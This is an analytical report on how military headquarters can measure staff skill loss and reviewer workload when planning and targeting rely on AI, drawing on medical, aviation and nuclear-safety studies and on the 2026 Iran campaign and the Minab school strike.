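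David Guthrie, in an essay for the Australian Army, fears that staffs will become "validators rather than thinkers" and asks what the warning signs would be. Frank Hoffman, in an essay in Mick Ryan's newsletter *Futura Doctrina*, suggests that students who lean heavily on AI may already have weaker critical thinking when they become officers. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the harm they describe could take a decade to show, when today's captains run their own headquarters.

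### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after it (145 of 648).

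The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the clinics could see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Detection still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

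*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the average number of adenomas per examination, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a fall of about 20 per cent, nearly the same proportion as the main result, but the study was probably too small to confirm it. The number of advanced adenomas, however, did not fall at all.

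Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, down from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it. That difference could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become less attentive even when using AI, or something else, such as workload, had lowered detection both with and without it.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits. A Norwegian trial gives this some support. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

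| Examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed reliably. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop that disappears once doctors stop using the tool would be a lost habit rather than a lost skill. But the software hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to depend on it. The data are also consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent.

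The trial also can't show whether AI held back the inexperienced doctors, because it had no comparison group that trained without AI. Their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, did not improve between their unaided phases, which were about 17 months apart, but it is unknown how much they would have learned without AI.

Together, the two studies give a headquarters reason to test how well officers plan without AI, both during a period of regular AI use and after a break from it. A network can fail without warning, and officers would then have had no break, so the lower result, like the one in the Polish study, would be the better guide to how they would perform.

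### Pilots and accountants

Research on airline pilots covers careers rather than months. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Planning is almost entirely cognitive, so this is a bad sign for planning staffs who rely on AI. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total experience did. If planning is similar, majors who spent years writing orders without AI will not keep the skill for long unless they continue to practise it.

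The studies that link pilots' practice to their skill are observational, and pilots who are good at manual flying may choose to do more of it. Regulators have acted on these studies anyway. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so. A headquarters that encourages planning without AI should therefore log how often staff do it.

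Office work may be a closer comparison. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system was not AI, and nobody had tested the accountants before they started using it.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments can show whether AI caused a difference, but most have lasted less than an hour and used puzzles or schoolwork. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then took it away without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who never had it. That gap probably overstates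 the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few problems, and weak participants could use AI to avoid exclusion. A second experiment with a proper pretest found a smaller gap, 71 per cent compared with 77 per cent.

Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The AI group had practised less and, in the first experiment, skipped more problems (20 per cent against 11), which looks more like the colonel's case than the major's. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the tool, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores. Participants were also paid whether or not their answers were correct, so they had less reason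 to persist than officers planning an attack.

Another experiment applies more directly to officers who are still learning. Scientific American reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a captain needs to check a machine's plan.

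AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It went mainly to students who asked the assistant for explanations. Among those who had it write for them, the improvement disappeared once they could no longer use it. A captain may therefore learn more by asking the software to explain a route than by pasting the route into an order.

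Good results with AI do not reliably predict how well people can work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles in three phases, and some of them could get help during the middle phase. Predictions of final-phase scores based on the middle phase were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. People tended to improve with practice, but those with easy access to help improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for those with none, though that difference could be chance. If the pattern is real, a junior officer who uses AI could improve every month and still fall behind earlier officers at the same stage.

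No published study appears to have followed a military staff's unaided planning over time. Small Wars Journal reports an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which AI sped up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis and filled gaps in officers' expertise, but those results concern planning with AI. Wilcox and Metcalf, who ran the War College wargames, call generative AI's effect on human cognition and decision making "unexplored".

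### How to run an unaided-performance test

A brigade could measure the effect on its own staff as follows:

1. Planners from outside the brigade write two missions, such as the river crossing and an attack through a mountain pass, and try them on other staffs until both prove equally difficult.
2. The controller divides the staff into teams at random. Half the teams plan the river crossing with AI and the mountain pass without it, and the other half do the reverse. Some teams start with the tools on and some with them off, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.
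3. For the unaided mission, the controller turns off the AI but leaves the maps, spreadsheets and documents. A harsher version also cuts the network.
4. Each officer solves a few short problems alone, with and without AI, so that a strong major can't hide a weak captain.
5. A clerk copies all the plans into the same format, because graders might recognise the software's prose. Two outside officers then score them against an agreed list of requirements, without knowing which teams had AI.
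6. The headquarters compares the unaided scores with the aided ones and with the baseline, meaning the scores from before, or early in, its use of AI. It repeats the test every six months with new missions.

The test missions should resemble those planners would face in an outage. Gan and Gan note that a tool may fail because the work has become unfamiliar, which leaves people with the hardest cases. The controller should also record how many planners take part. If the brigade has cut its planning cell from 12 officers to eight because the software saves time, unaided performance may fall even though nobody has forgotten anything. The brigade has still become dependent on the software, but refresher training won't make up for the missing officers.

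Seeded errors can show whether officers still find mistakes in a plan when no software checks it for them. For this, Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that officers catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they object to. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. A staff that catches half the errors and objects to 5 per cent of sound items has a *d*′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. If the same staff became more suspicious but no better at telling good items from bad, and objected to 20 per cent of sound items, it would catch about 79 per cent of errors and its *d*′ would stay the same.

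The measure needs a lot of data. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound items, its standard error is about 0.25. If the staff's hit rate fell from 50 to 35 per cent over a year, *d*′ would drop by about 0.39, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size between two such tests. One brigade is unlikely to plant even 100 errors, so an army would have to pool results from several brigades to detect a moderate decline.

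### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Six majors and six captains solve short planning problems alone, and graders mark their answers out of 100. During the year, three of the captains leave and new ones replace them.

| Average score | Before AI | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | – | 74 | 81 |
| Without AI | 62 | 60 | 51 |
| Gap | – | 14 | 30 |

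A commander who saw only the first row would think planning was improving, but it is improving only when officers use the software. The gap between aided and unaided scores is a poor indicator on its own, because it would also widen if the software got better while the officers stayed the same. Here it grew by 16 points between the two later tests, 7 from better aided work and 9 from worse unaided work. Comparing the unaided scores with the baseline reveals the decline.

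| Unaided score | Before AI | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six majors | 66 | 62 |
| Three captains who stayed | 58 | 50 |
| Three captains who left | 58 | – |
| Three new captains | – | 30 |

Nearly two thirds of the 11-point fall comes from the change of captains. New captains are always less skilled, so the brigade should compare them with captains who had been in the job as long before AI arrived. If those earlier captains had averaged 46, ordinary turnover would explain 3 points of the fall. The 16-point difference between the two groups would suggest that the new captains are not learning what their predecessors learned, although with only three new captains, it may also reflect who happened to arrive.

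To separate lost skill from lost habit, the brigade could retest everyone after a day of practice without AI. If the captains who stayed improved from 50 to 57, they were mostly out of practice. If the new captains improved only from 30 to 33, they need proper training.

### When the loss is acceptable

On average, this brigade is better off with AI, because its expected score exceeds the old 62 as long as the software works for more than about 37 per cent of its planning. People accept the same trade with calculators. Few engineers can still do long division quickly, but a calculator is cheap, works without a network, and is easy to replace. Forgetting how to read a paper map is also a minor problem for most drivers, because getting lost delays them by half an hour.

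A brigade can't rely on having AI available in combat. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, points out that AI planning systems need connectivity, data, computing power and electricity, and that enemies attack these first, by jamming, hacking and striking communications relays and power supplies. For the same reason, armies kept teaching soldiers to use a compass and paper map after adopting GPS. Running smaller models on local computers would reduce the dependence on networks, but the computers would still need power and up-to-date intelligence.

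An average also hides how bad the worst moments are. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of organisations that choose how much to practise. A better automated checker makes each hour of human practice less useful while the checker works, so a sensible organisation practises less. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8 per cent of errors overall, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. During outages, it missed 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent. The model assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. In war, an enemy can jam the network and feed the staff false reports at the same time, so the outage figure matters more than the proportion of time spent in outages suggests.

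A commander therefore has to judge both whether the average has improved and whether a plan that scores 51 is good enough to fight with. If graders consider any plan below 55 unworkable, a brigade scoring 51 has a problem even if outages are rare.

The brigade can solve this problem without giving up AI. Suppose a monthly day of planning by hand would keep the unaided score at 60 but, by taking time from other training, lower the aided score from 81 to 80. The practice would raise the average score if the software were unavailable for more than 10 per cent of planning, and would keep the brigade above 55 with or without the software. In an article for the Modern War Institute, officers who used AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk also advise staffs to rehearse without it.

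A planning staff can lose its AI supplier as well as its network. Defense One reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and was working to replace them while military planners, including some in the Middle East, still used them. A staff in that position would probably get another company's model, so it would be useful to test how well staff plan after switching tools at a day's notice, as well as with the tools turned off.

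If the AI failed and no replacement were available, retraining would come too late to help with the first plans. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10 per cent of their capability each period and new training starts to help after four periods. To stay at the required level until then, a staff must begin with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times that level. A real staff would need a smaller reserve because they would get practice by planning by hand during the outage.

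### Lost baselines, lost time and rehearsed tests

By late 2026 most of the Pentagon's staff had used generative AI, so it may be too late to find out how well many headquarters planned before they adopted it. They can still test their staff now and use the result as an early baseline, but that baseline will not show any decline that has already happened. Where a new tool has not arrived, an army could introduce it to units in random order, as Gan and Gan propose, and compare units that have it with units still waiting. It could also have graders score old exercise plans alongside new ones, if the missions were similar enough.

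Matching a baseline from before units had AI tools might not be enough, however, because units at the Army's training centres were already planning badly then. A fixed standard, such as producing a workable brigade order within 12 hours, can be applied without knowing how units scored in the past.

The tests also take time from other training. Two 12-hour exercises a year for 12 planners would take 288 officer-hours, a little over 1 per cent of their working time if each works 1,800 hours a year. Writing missions and grading plans would take more time. But unlike most inspections, an unaided test is also practice, and a headquarters could combine it with the drills it should already hold for network failures. Other professions require much more time. Licensed US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active, and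 must also pass an operating test every year.

Staffs will prepare for a test they know about. If the brigade spends the week before the test planning by hand, its score will reflect what the staff can do after a week's practice rather than on an ordinary day. That practice does some good, particularly for captains who would otherwise never write a movement table, but the headquarters also needs a test on a random day with no warning. If the staff scores 60 with notice and 45 without, its officers can still recover the skill, and the commander knows how much worse the first plan after a sudden outage is likely to be.

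## Measuring whether people have time to check

A staff that plans well by hand can still miss the software's mistakes if nobody has time to look for them. The simplest indicator of workload is the time available for each item:

minutes per item = reviewers × hours available × 60 ÷ items to review

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. If the software produces 1,000 items a day for them to check, they have 14.4 minutes for each, if they do nothing else. At 5,000 items they have less than three minutes each, and the headquarters would need 100 reviewers to get back to 14.4. If meals, briefings and handovers take a quarter of each shift, the 14.4 minutes falls to 10.8.

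Unlike the overreliance rate, this indicator doesn't require knowing which items are wrong. A headquarters can calculate it before the shift begins, in time to find more reviewers or reduce the workload.

### What the average hides

Items don't all take the same time. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 need four minutes each and the other 100 need two hours. A proper check of everything would take 15,600 minutes, which is 1,200 more than the reviewers have, even though the average of 14.4 minutes is more than three times what most items need. Either ten of the hardest items get no check at all, or everybody hurries. A better indicator is therefore the load:

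load = minutes that proper checks would take ÷ minutes available

The ratio here is 15,600 ÷ 14,400, or 108 per cent. The headquarters can estimate how long a proper check takes by timing experienced officers as they look for deliberately planted errors in each type of item.

Work also arrives unevenly. If 500 items arrive in the first two hours and must be answered within that time, the 20 reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each. Some items need a specialist. If 200 of the day's items concern bridges and only two of the reviewers are engineers, the engineers have 7.2 minutes for each of those items, even if the other reviewers have time to spare.

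Even a perfect estimate of available time is only an upper limit on how long a reviewer spends checking. An officer with 14 minutes to review an item may approve it after ten seconds and spend the rest of the time on other work.

### The Iran campaign

Most public figures on volume come from targeting, particularly in the US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 342 a day. At that average rate, the invented headquarters would have 42 minutes per strike, nearly three times as long as at the first day's rate.

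Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim in the book *Project Maven* that the programme has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. That many strikes would be more than a third of the campaign's total, so the figure is probably the number of targets the system can process in a day, not the number attacked.

These numbers don't show how much time real reviewers had, because they don't include the number of reviewers. One target may also need several strikes, so there may have been fewer targets than strikes. And some of the first day's targets were probably on lists long before the war. If so, staffs could have examined them for months, and dividing 24 hours by 1,000 might greatly understate the time available.

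Officials have described Maven's role mostly in terms of speed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the number of users had quadrupled and that the time needed to synchronise Central Command's targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said that AI tools sift data in seconds but that humans will always make the final decisions (Newswav, *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*). His assurance does not establish how well people check the AI's output, since a person can make a final decision in an hour or in a second.

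Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that relied on more than 2,000 people. If both handled the same number of targets in the same hours, the newer team had about a hundredth of the staff time per target. Many of the 2,000 presumably collected and moved data instead of checking it, so the time for checks may have fallen by less.

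### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Some earlier reports put the death toll above 170.

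The basic error is fairly well established. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had preliminarily found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. Drawing on Bloomberg's interviews with officials, Chennamkulath (2026) adds in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

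It is less clear whether AI played any role. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said people were at fault. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines, as well as the old intelligence. In October, Bloomberg reported that the nearly finished report attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI, and that the Pentagon would not publish it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

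These accounts can all be true. People left the record out of date, and a staff may then have relied on software that repeated it. But the later claims come from anonymous officials, and the published accounts don't establish what any AI system did with this target. Software may have made a strike on the first day more likely if it moved the old entry up a priority list, but may have changed very little if it only displayed the entry. The same database error could have led to the same strike without AI. Investigators reportedly counted overreliance on AI among several causes, but the evidence doesn't show that AI chose the school.

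It is also not clear that reviewers were simply too busy. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts what three sources told CNN: officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development software contained alerts. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of the process. A UN fact-finding mission, whose report the US State Department rejected, called the school "clearly identifiable". Someone looking at a recent image might have needed only a few minutes to see the playground.

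If those sources are right, minutes per item would have been the wrong indicator. A headquarters would have learned more from the share of old-data alerts that staff dismissed without opening a newer source. If the software raises 200 such alerts in a week and officers close 150 without opening a newer source, the headquarters has 150 unverified items, whatever its average review time.

What reviewers check against also matters. A bill that three House members introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Minab, the out-of-date intelligence record could have counted as that source, and checking the coordinates against it would have confirmed the mistake. Software might be more likely to catch such an error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick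 thousands of targets* describes a proposal for automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for people to examine.

### The September hearing

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, which would hold any records of how long reviews take.

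Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the hearing, reports the conclusion that the person deciding needs enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The workload formula measures only time. A reviewer with a free hour but no image newer than the database lacks information. A captain in the fictional brigade who notices that the load limit is wrong but can't delay the order lacks authority. A headquarters with a workload of 50 per cent could still lack both.

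### The dispute over 20 seconds

The best-known figure for time spent checking comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant before authorising a strike. His sources, anonymous intelligence officers, said they mainly checked whether the target was a man.

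The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post* and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

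Neither reply shows how long the reviews took. A rule that analysts must examine every target doesn't establish how long they spent on each one. A confidence level determines which names a commander will accept, but an officer can still approve those names quickly or slowly. Some officers may have spent 20 seconds per target in some weeks while others spent much longer. Without published logs, the 20-second figure remains an allegation about some reviews, and a defence organisation shouldn't treat it as a measured average.

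The 20-second figure is still useful for testing the formula. If the 20 reviewers in the invented headquarters spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 items, they would use fewer than six of their 240 hours, but the formula would still show 14.4 minutes per item. Whether 20 seconds is too short depends on what the reviewer has to decide. It could be long enough to tell whether a recorded voice is a man's, but not to judge whether he belongs to an armed group.

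### Fewer and longer items in planning

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department had used many AI decision-support systems for strike planning in the Iran war. But writing one brigade order is different from approving hundreds of targets, so neither 14.4 minutes nor 20 seconds works as a standard for both. The gap between the time available and the time used is a useful measure for both, though averages pose the same problem in each.

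Checking a plan often means working out its estimates again. Suppose the software writes that the enemy's reserve will need five hours to reach the bridge. To check this, an officer has to find out where the reserve is, which roads it can use, how fast it moves and how long it needs to get ready. Reading the sentence carefully for ten minutes won't tell him whether it is right. If the reserve has 60 kilometres to cover at 20 kilometres an hour and needs an hour to form up, the answer is four hours, not five. He may also have to ask whether 20 kilometres an hour is realistic at night.

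In another invented case, six officers in the brigade each set aside two hours to check an order that AI has drafted. That gives them 720 minutes for 60 items, or an average of 12 minutes per item. Fifty of the items are grid references, timings and unit names that take four minutes each to check, and ten are estimates that take an hour each. Checking everything properly would take 800 minutes, a load of 111 per cent. If the officers start with the easy items, they can finish all 50 and eight of the estimates. They will have checked 97 per cent of the items, but the two unchecked estimates could be when the enemy's reserve will arrive and how much weight the bridge can bear.

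Planners usually have more control over their workload than target reviewers do. Software like that in the Air Force experiments can produce ten courses of action almost immediately, and war-gaming each for an hour would use up ten of the brigade's 12 hours, but the staff can ask for three instead. In targeting, the number of items depends more on the pace of the campaign.

Staff also need time to fix the errors they find. If an engineer discovers in the third hour that the bridge can't carry tanks, the staff still have nine hours to find another crossing. If he discovers it in the twelfth, the commander has to delay the order or send it out with a known fault. The brigade should therefore record how much planning time was left when it found each serious error. It can increase that time by checking the few estimates the whole plan depends on as soon as they exist, instead of waiting for the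 finished order.

### Whether AI gives time back

Supporters of these tools expect them to leave people more time to think. Retired General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. A planner who no longer spends the morning copying unit locations onto a map could spend it thinking about the enemy's reserve. The brigade that used AI at Fort Polk did save planning time.

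Saving time on drafting doesn't guarantee more time for checking, though. A headquarters can also use the hours to handle more items, decide sooner or cut its staff, and war creates strong pressure to decide sooner. KTVZ quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs will have to decide. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo of the first day in Iran at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This suggests that Central Command used at least some of the saved time to strike faster, although tempo also depends on the number of aircraft and missiles available, and reviewers may also have gained time.

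Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula says the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. Workload can blur this distinction even if no rule changes and the software gains no new authority, because the number of items can rise until people can no longer examine what they approve.

Planning staffs have a better chance of keeping the time that software saves, because they have one order to write and often a fixed deadline. The invented figures below show two brigades whose software saves each of them four hours of collecting and drafting.

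| Hours of planning | Before AI | First brigade with AI | Second brigade with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and drafting | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking facts and estimates | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| War-gaming and discussion | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total before the order goes out | 12 | 11 | 6 |

A report that AI had saved four hours of drafting would be true of both brigades, even though the first doubled its time for checking and the second halved it. The second may still have made the better choice if its battalions needed the six extra hours to scout the river and move their guns. Its commander would need results from seeded errors, as well as the time spent checking, to know how the shorter check affected the staff's ability to catch mistakes.

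### What to log

To tell these brigades apart, a headquarters would have to record:

- when AI output reached a reviewer, when the reviewer opened it and when he approved or rejected it;
- which sources outside the tool he opened, and how old they were;
- how many items were waiting, and how many qualified people were on duty;
- which alerts he dismissed, and on what evidence;
- how the staff divided its planning hours before and after it received the tool.

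Defence organisations may lack even more basic records. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Tech Policy Press) reports that when people pressed the US government about civilian deaths in 2024 strikes in Iraq, the War Department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. A department that can't determine whether AI was used can't calculate how long anyone spent checking the AI's output. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes that Congress question officials about AI targeting and protections against civilian harm. Members could begin by asking for the number of reviewers and the distribution of their review times.

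Logged review times don't reliably show whether someone checked an item. An item can stay open on a screen for half an hour while the reviewer is at lunch, and two officers may settle a question at the map table without touching the computer. If a commander orders a minimum of ten minutes per item, some reviewers will open it, wait and click. Very short times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a 30-page engineer report in 40 seconds, so the share of approvals made faster than a person could read the necessary evidence is a minimum estimate of the share that went unchecked. The brigade should exclude items that a colleague had already checked from this calculation.

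An exercise can then show how much checking time is useful. The controller gives comparable teams the same seeded errors, with 15 minutes per item for some, ten for others and five for the rest. If they catch 60, 58 and 30 per cent of the errors respectively, cutting the time from 15 minutes to ten makes little difference, but cutting it from ten to five nearly halves the number caught. The teams would have to repeat the test with estimates as well as grid references, because five minutes may be ample for checking one but far too short for the other.

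## Turning a measurement into a warning level

If the brigade's officers miss 20 per cent of the seeded errors in an exercise, the commander can't tell from that figure alone whether to worry. The staff may have missed just as many last year, or may have had an unlucky day. To use the figure as a warning, the headquarters has to choose the indicator, record a baseline, set the value at which it will act, and decide who is told and what they do. It should settle all of this before the exercise, because a staff that has just done badly will find reasons to dismiss the result.

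The brigade's standing orders could set out the indicator, baseline, threshold and response in a few lines. The indicator is the share of seeded errors that the staff misses in its half-yearly exercise. The baseline is 10 per cent, the average of its early exercises with the software. If the staff misses five or more of the 20 errors, the exercise controller tells the brigade commander and the division the same day, and the staff takes a longer test within a month.

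Civil aviation has used chains like this for years. Kenya's aviation regulator, the KCAA, advises companies in *Safety Performance Management* (2023) not to judge their safety mainly by counting accidents. Accidents are so rare that a low count can make an unsafe company look safe, and the count arrives too late to act on. Counting failed operations would mislead an army in the same way. The regulator recommends combining such outcomes with measures of everyday work. For the brigade, that could mean tracking both the errors battalions find in the orders they receive and the time officers had to check those orders.

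### Distance from the organisation's own past

One way to set a warning level is to look for results that are unusual for the organisation itself. Factories have done this since the 1920s with control charts, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised. A control chart plots results in the order they occur, with one line at the baseline average and another at a limit that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The distance between the lines is a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average.

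The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets three alert levels in this way. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives the formulas:

alert level = *µ* + *k* × SD, for *k* = 1, 2 and 3

SD = √(Σ(*x* − *µ*)² ÷ *N*)

Here *x* is each past result, *µ* is their average and *N* is the number of results. In ICAO's worked case, the rates for 2012 to 2015 are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3, and each rate differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The alert levels for 2016 are therefore 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5.

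The rate had already reached the lowest of these levels in two of the four baseline years, so a single result of 3.5 in 2016 would mean very little. Airlines and regulators usually act on one result above the highest level, two in a row above the middle one, or three in a row above the lowest. Four is also a small number of results from which to estimate a standard deviation. Dividing by *N* − 1, as statisticians usually do with a small sample, would raise the highest level from 4.5 to about 4.7.

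A brigade that measures a percentage can estimate the standard deviation without years of results. If its officers normally miss a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, the standard deviation of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). With a normal miss rate of 10 per cent and 20 errors, the standard deviation is 6.7 percentage points, so a warning level set two standard deviations above the average is 23.4 per cent, or just under five misses. With 100 errors, the standard deviation is 3 points and the warning level is 16 per cent.

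Alert levels based on past results can hide a slow decline. Tanzania's aviation regulator, the TCAA, resets them every year or two in a sample chart. Suppose the brigade resets its levels every year, its standard deviation stays at 3 points, and its miss rate rises by 2 points a year. The rate would double from 10 to 20 per cent in five years, but each year's average would be 4 points below the level set two standard deviations above the previous year's average. If the brigade also kept the original level of 16 per cent on the chart, the average would reach it in the third year. Resetting makes sense after a major software update, but the old level should stay on the chart.

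### Bands tied to consequences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates every reactor using the same fixed bands. Green means performance is in the expected range, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious departures from it. One indicator counts unplanned scrams, or emergency shutdowns, over the past four quarters and adjusts the count to 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a score above 3 is white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red. A reactor with four scrams in 8,000 hours scores 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or 3.5, which is white.

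The gap between 6 and 25 is large because both limits are based on accident risk. The NRC used engineering models of reactors to find the scram rate that would add one core-damage accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and started yellow there. Red starts at the rate that would add ten times as much risk. The NRC set the line between green and white statistically, so that about 95 per cent of plants would be green, then used the models to confirm that a plant at the line would add little risk. It preferred this method to using the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised that figure and made the limit too lenient.

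If an army with 40 brigades copied the 95 per cent rule, it would investigate only the two that miss the most errors. The other 38 would still be rated green, even if all 40 had stopped checking the same software. The regulator's risk models guard against this problem, but no army has published an equivalent model linking missed errors in a plan to lost battles or dead soldiers.

The brigade could do a cruder version of the same calculation:

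highest acceptable overreliance rate = tolerated uncaught errors per recommendation ÷ the tool's error rate

If the commander tolerates one serious uncaught error per 100 recommendations and the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of them, the limit on the share of errors that go uncaught is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. An update that cut the tool's error rate to 3 per cent would raise the limit to 33 per cent. To set the limit this way, the commander has to state how much harm is acceptable, though one in 100 is still a judgement.

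The NRC has had to rely on judgement too. It set no yellow or red band for unplanned changes in a reactor's power because it couldn't connect them directly to risk. It based the white band on the industry average plus one standard deviation, then lowered the limit from 8 to 6 after looking at more data.

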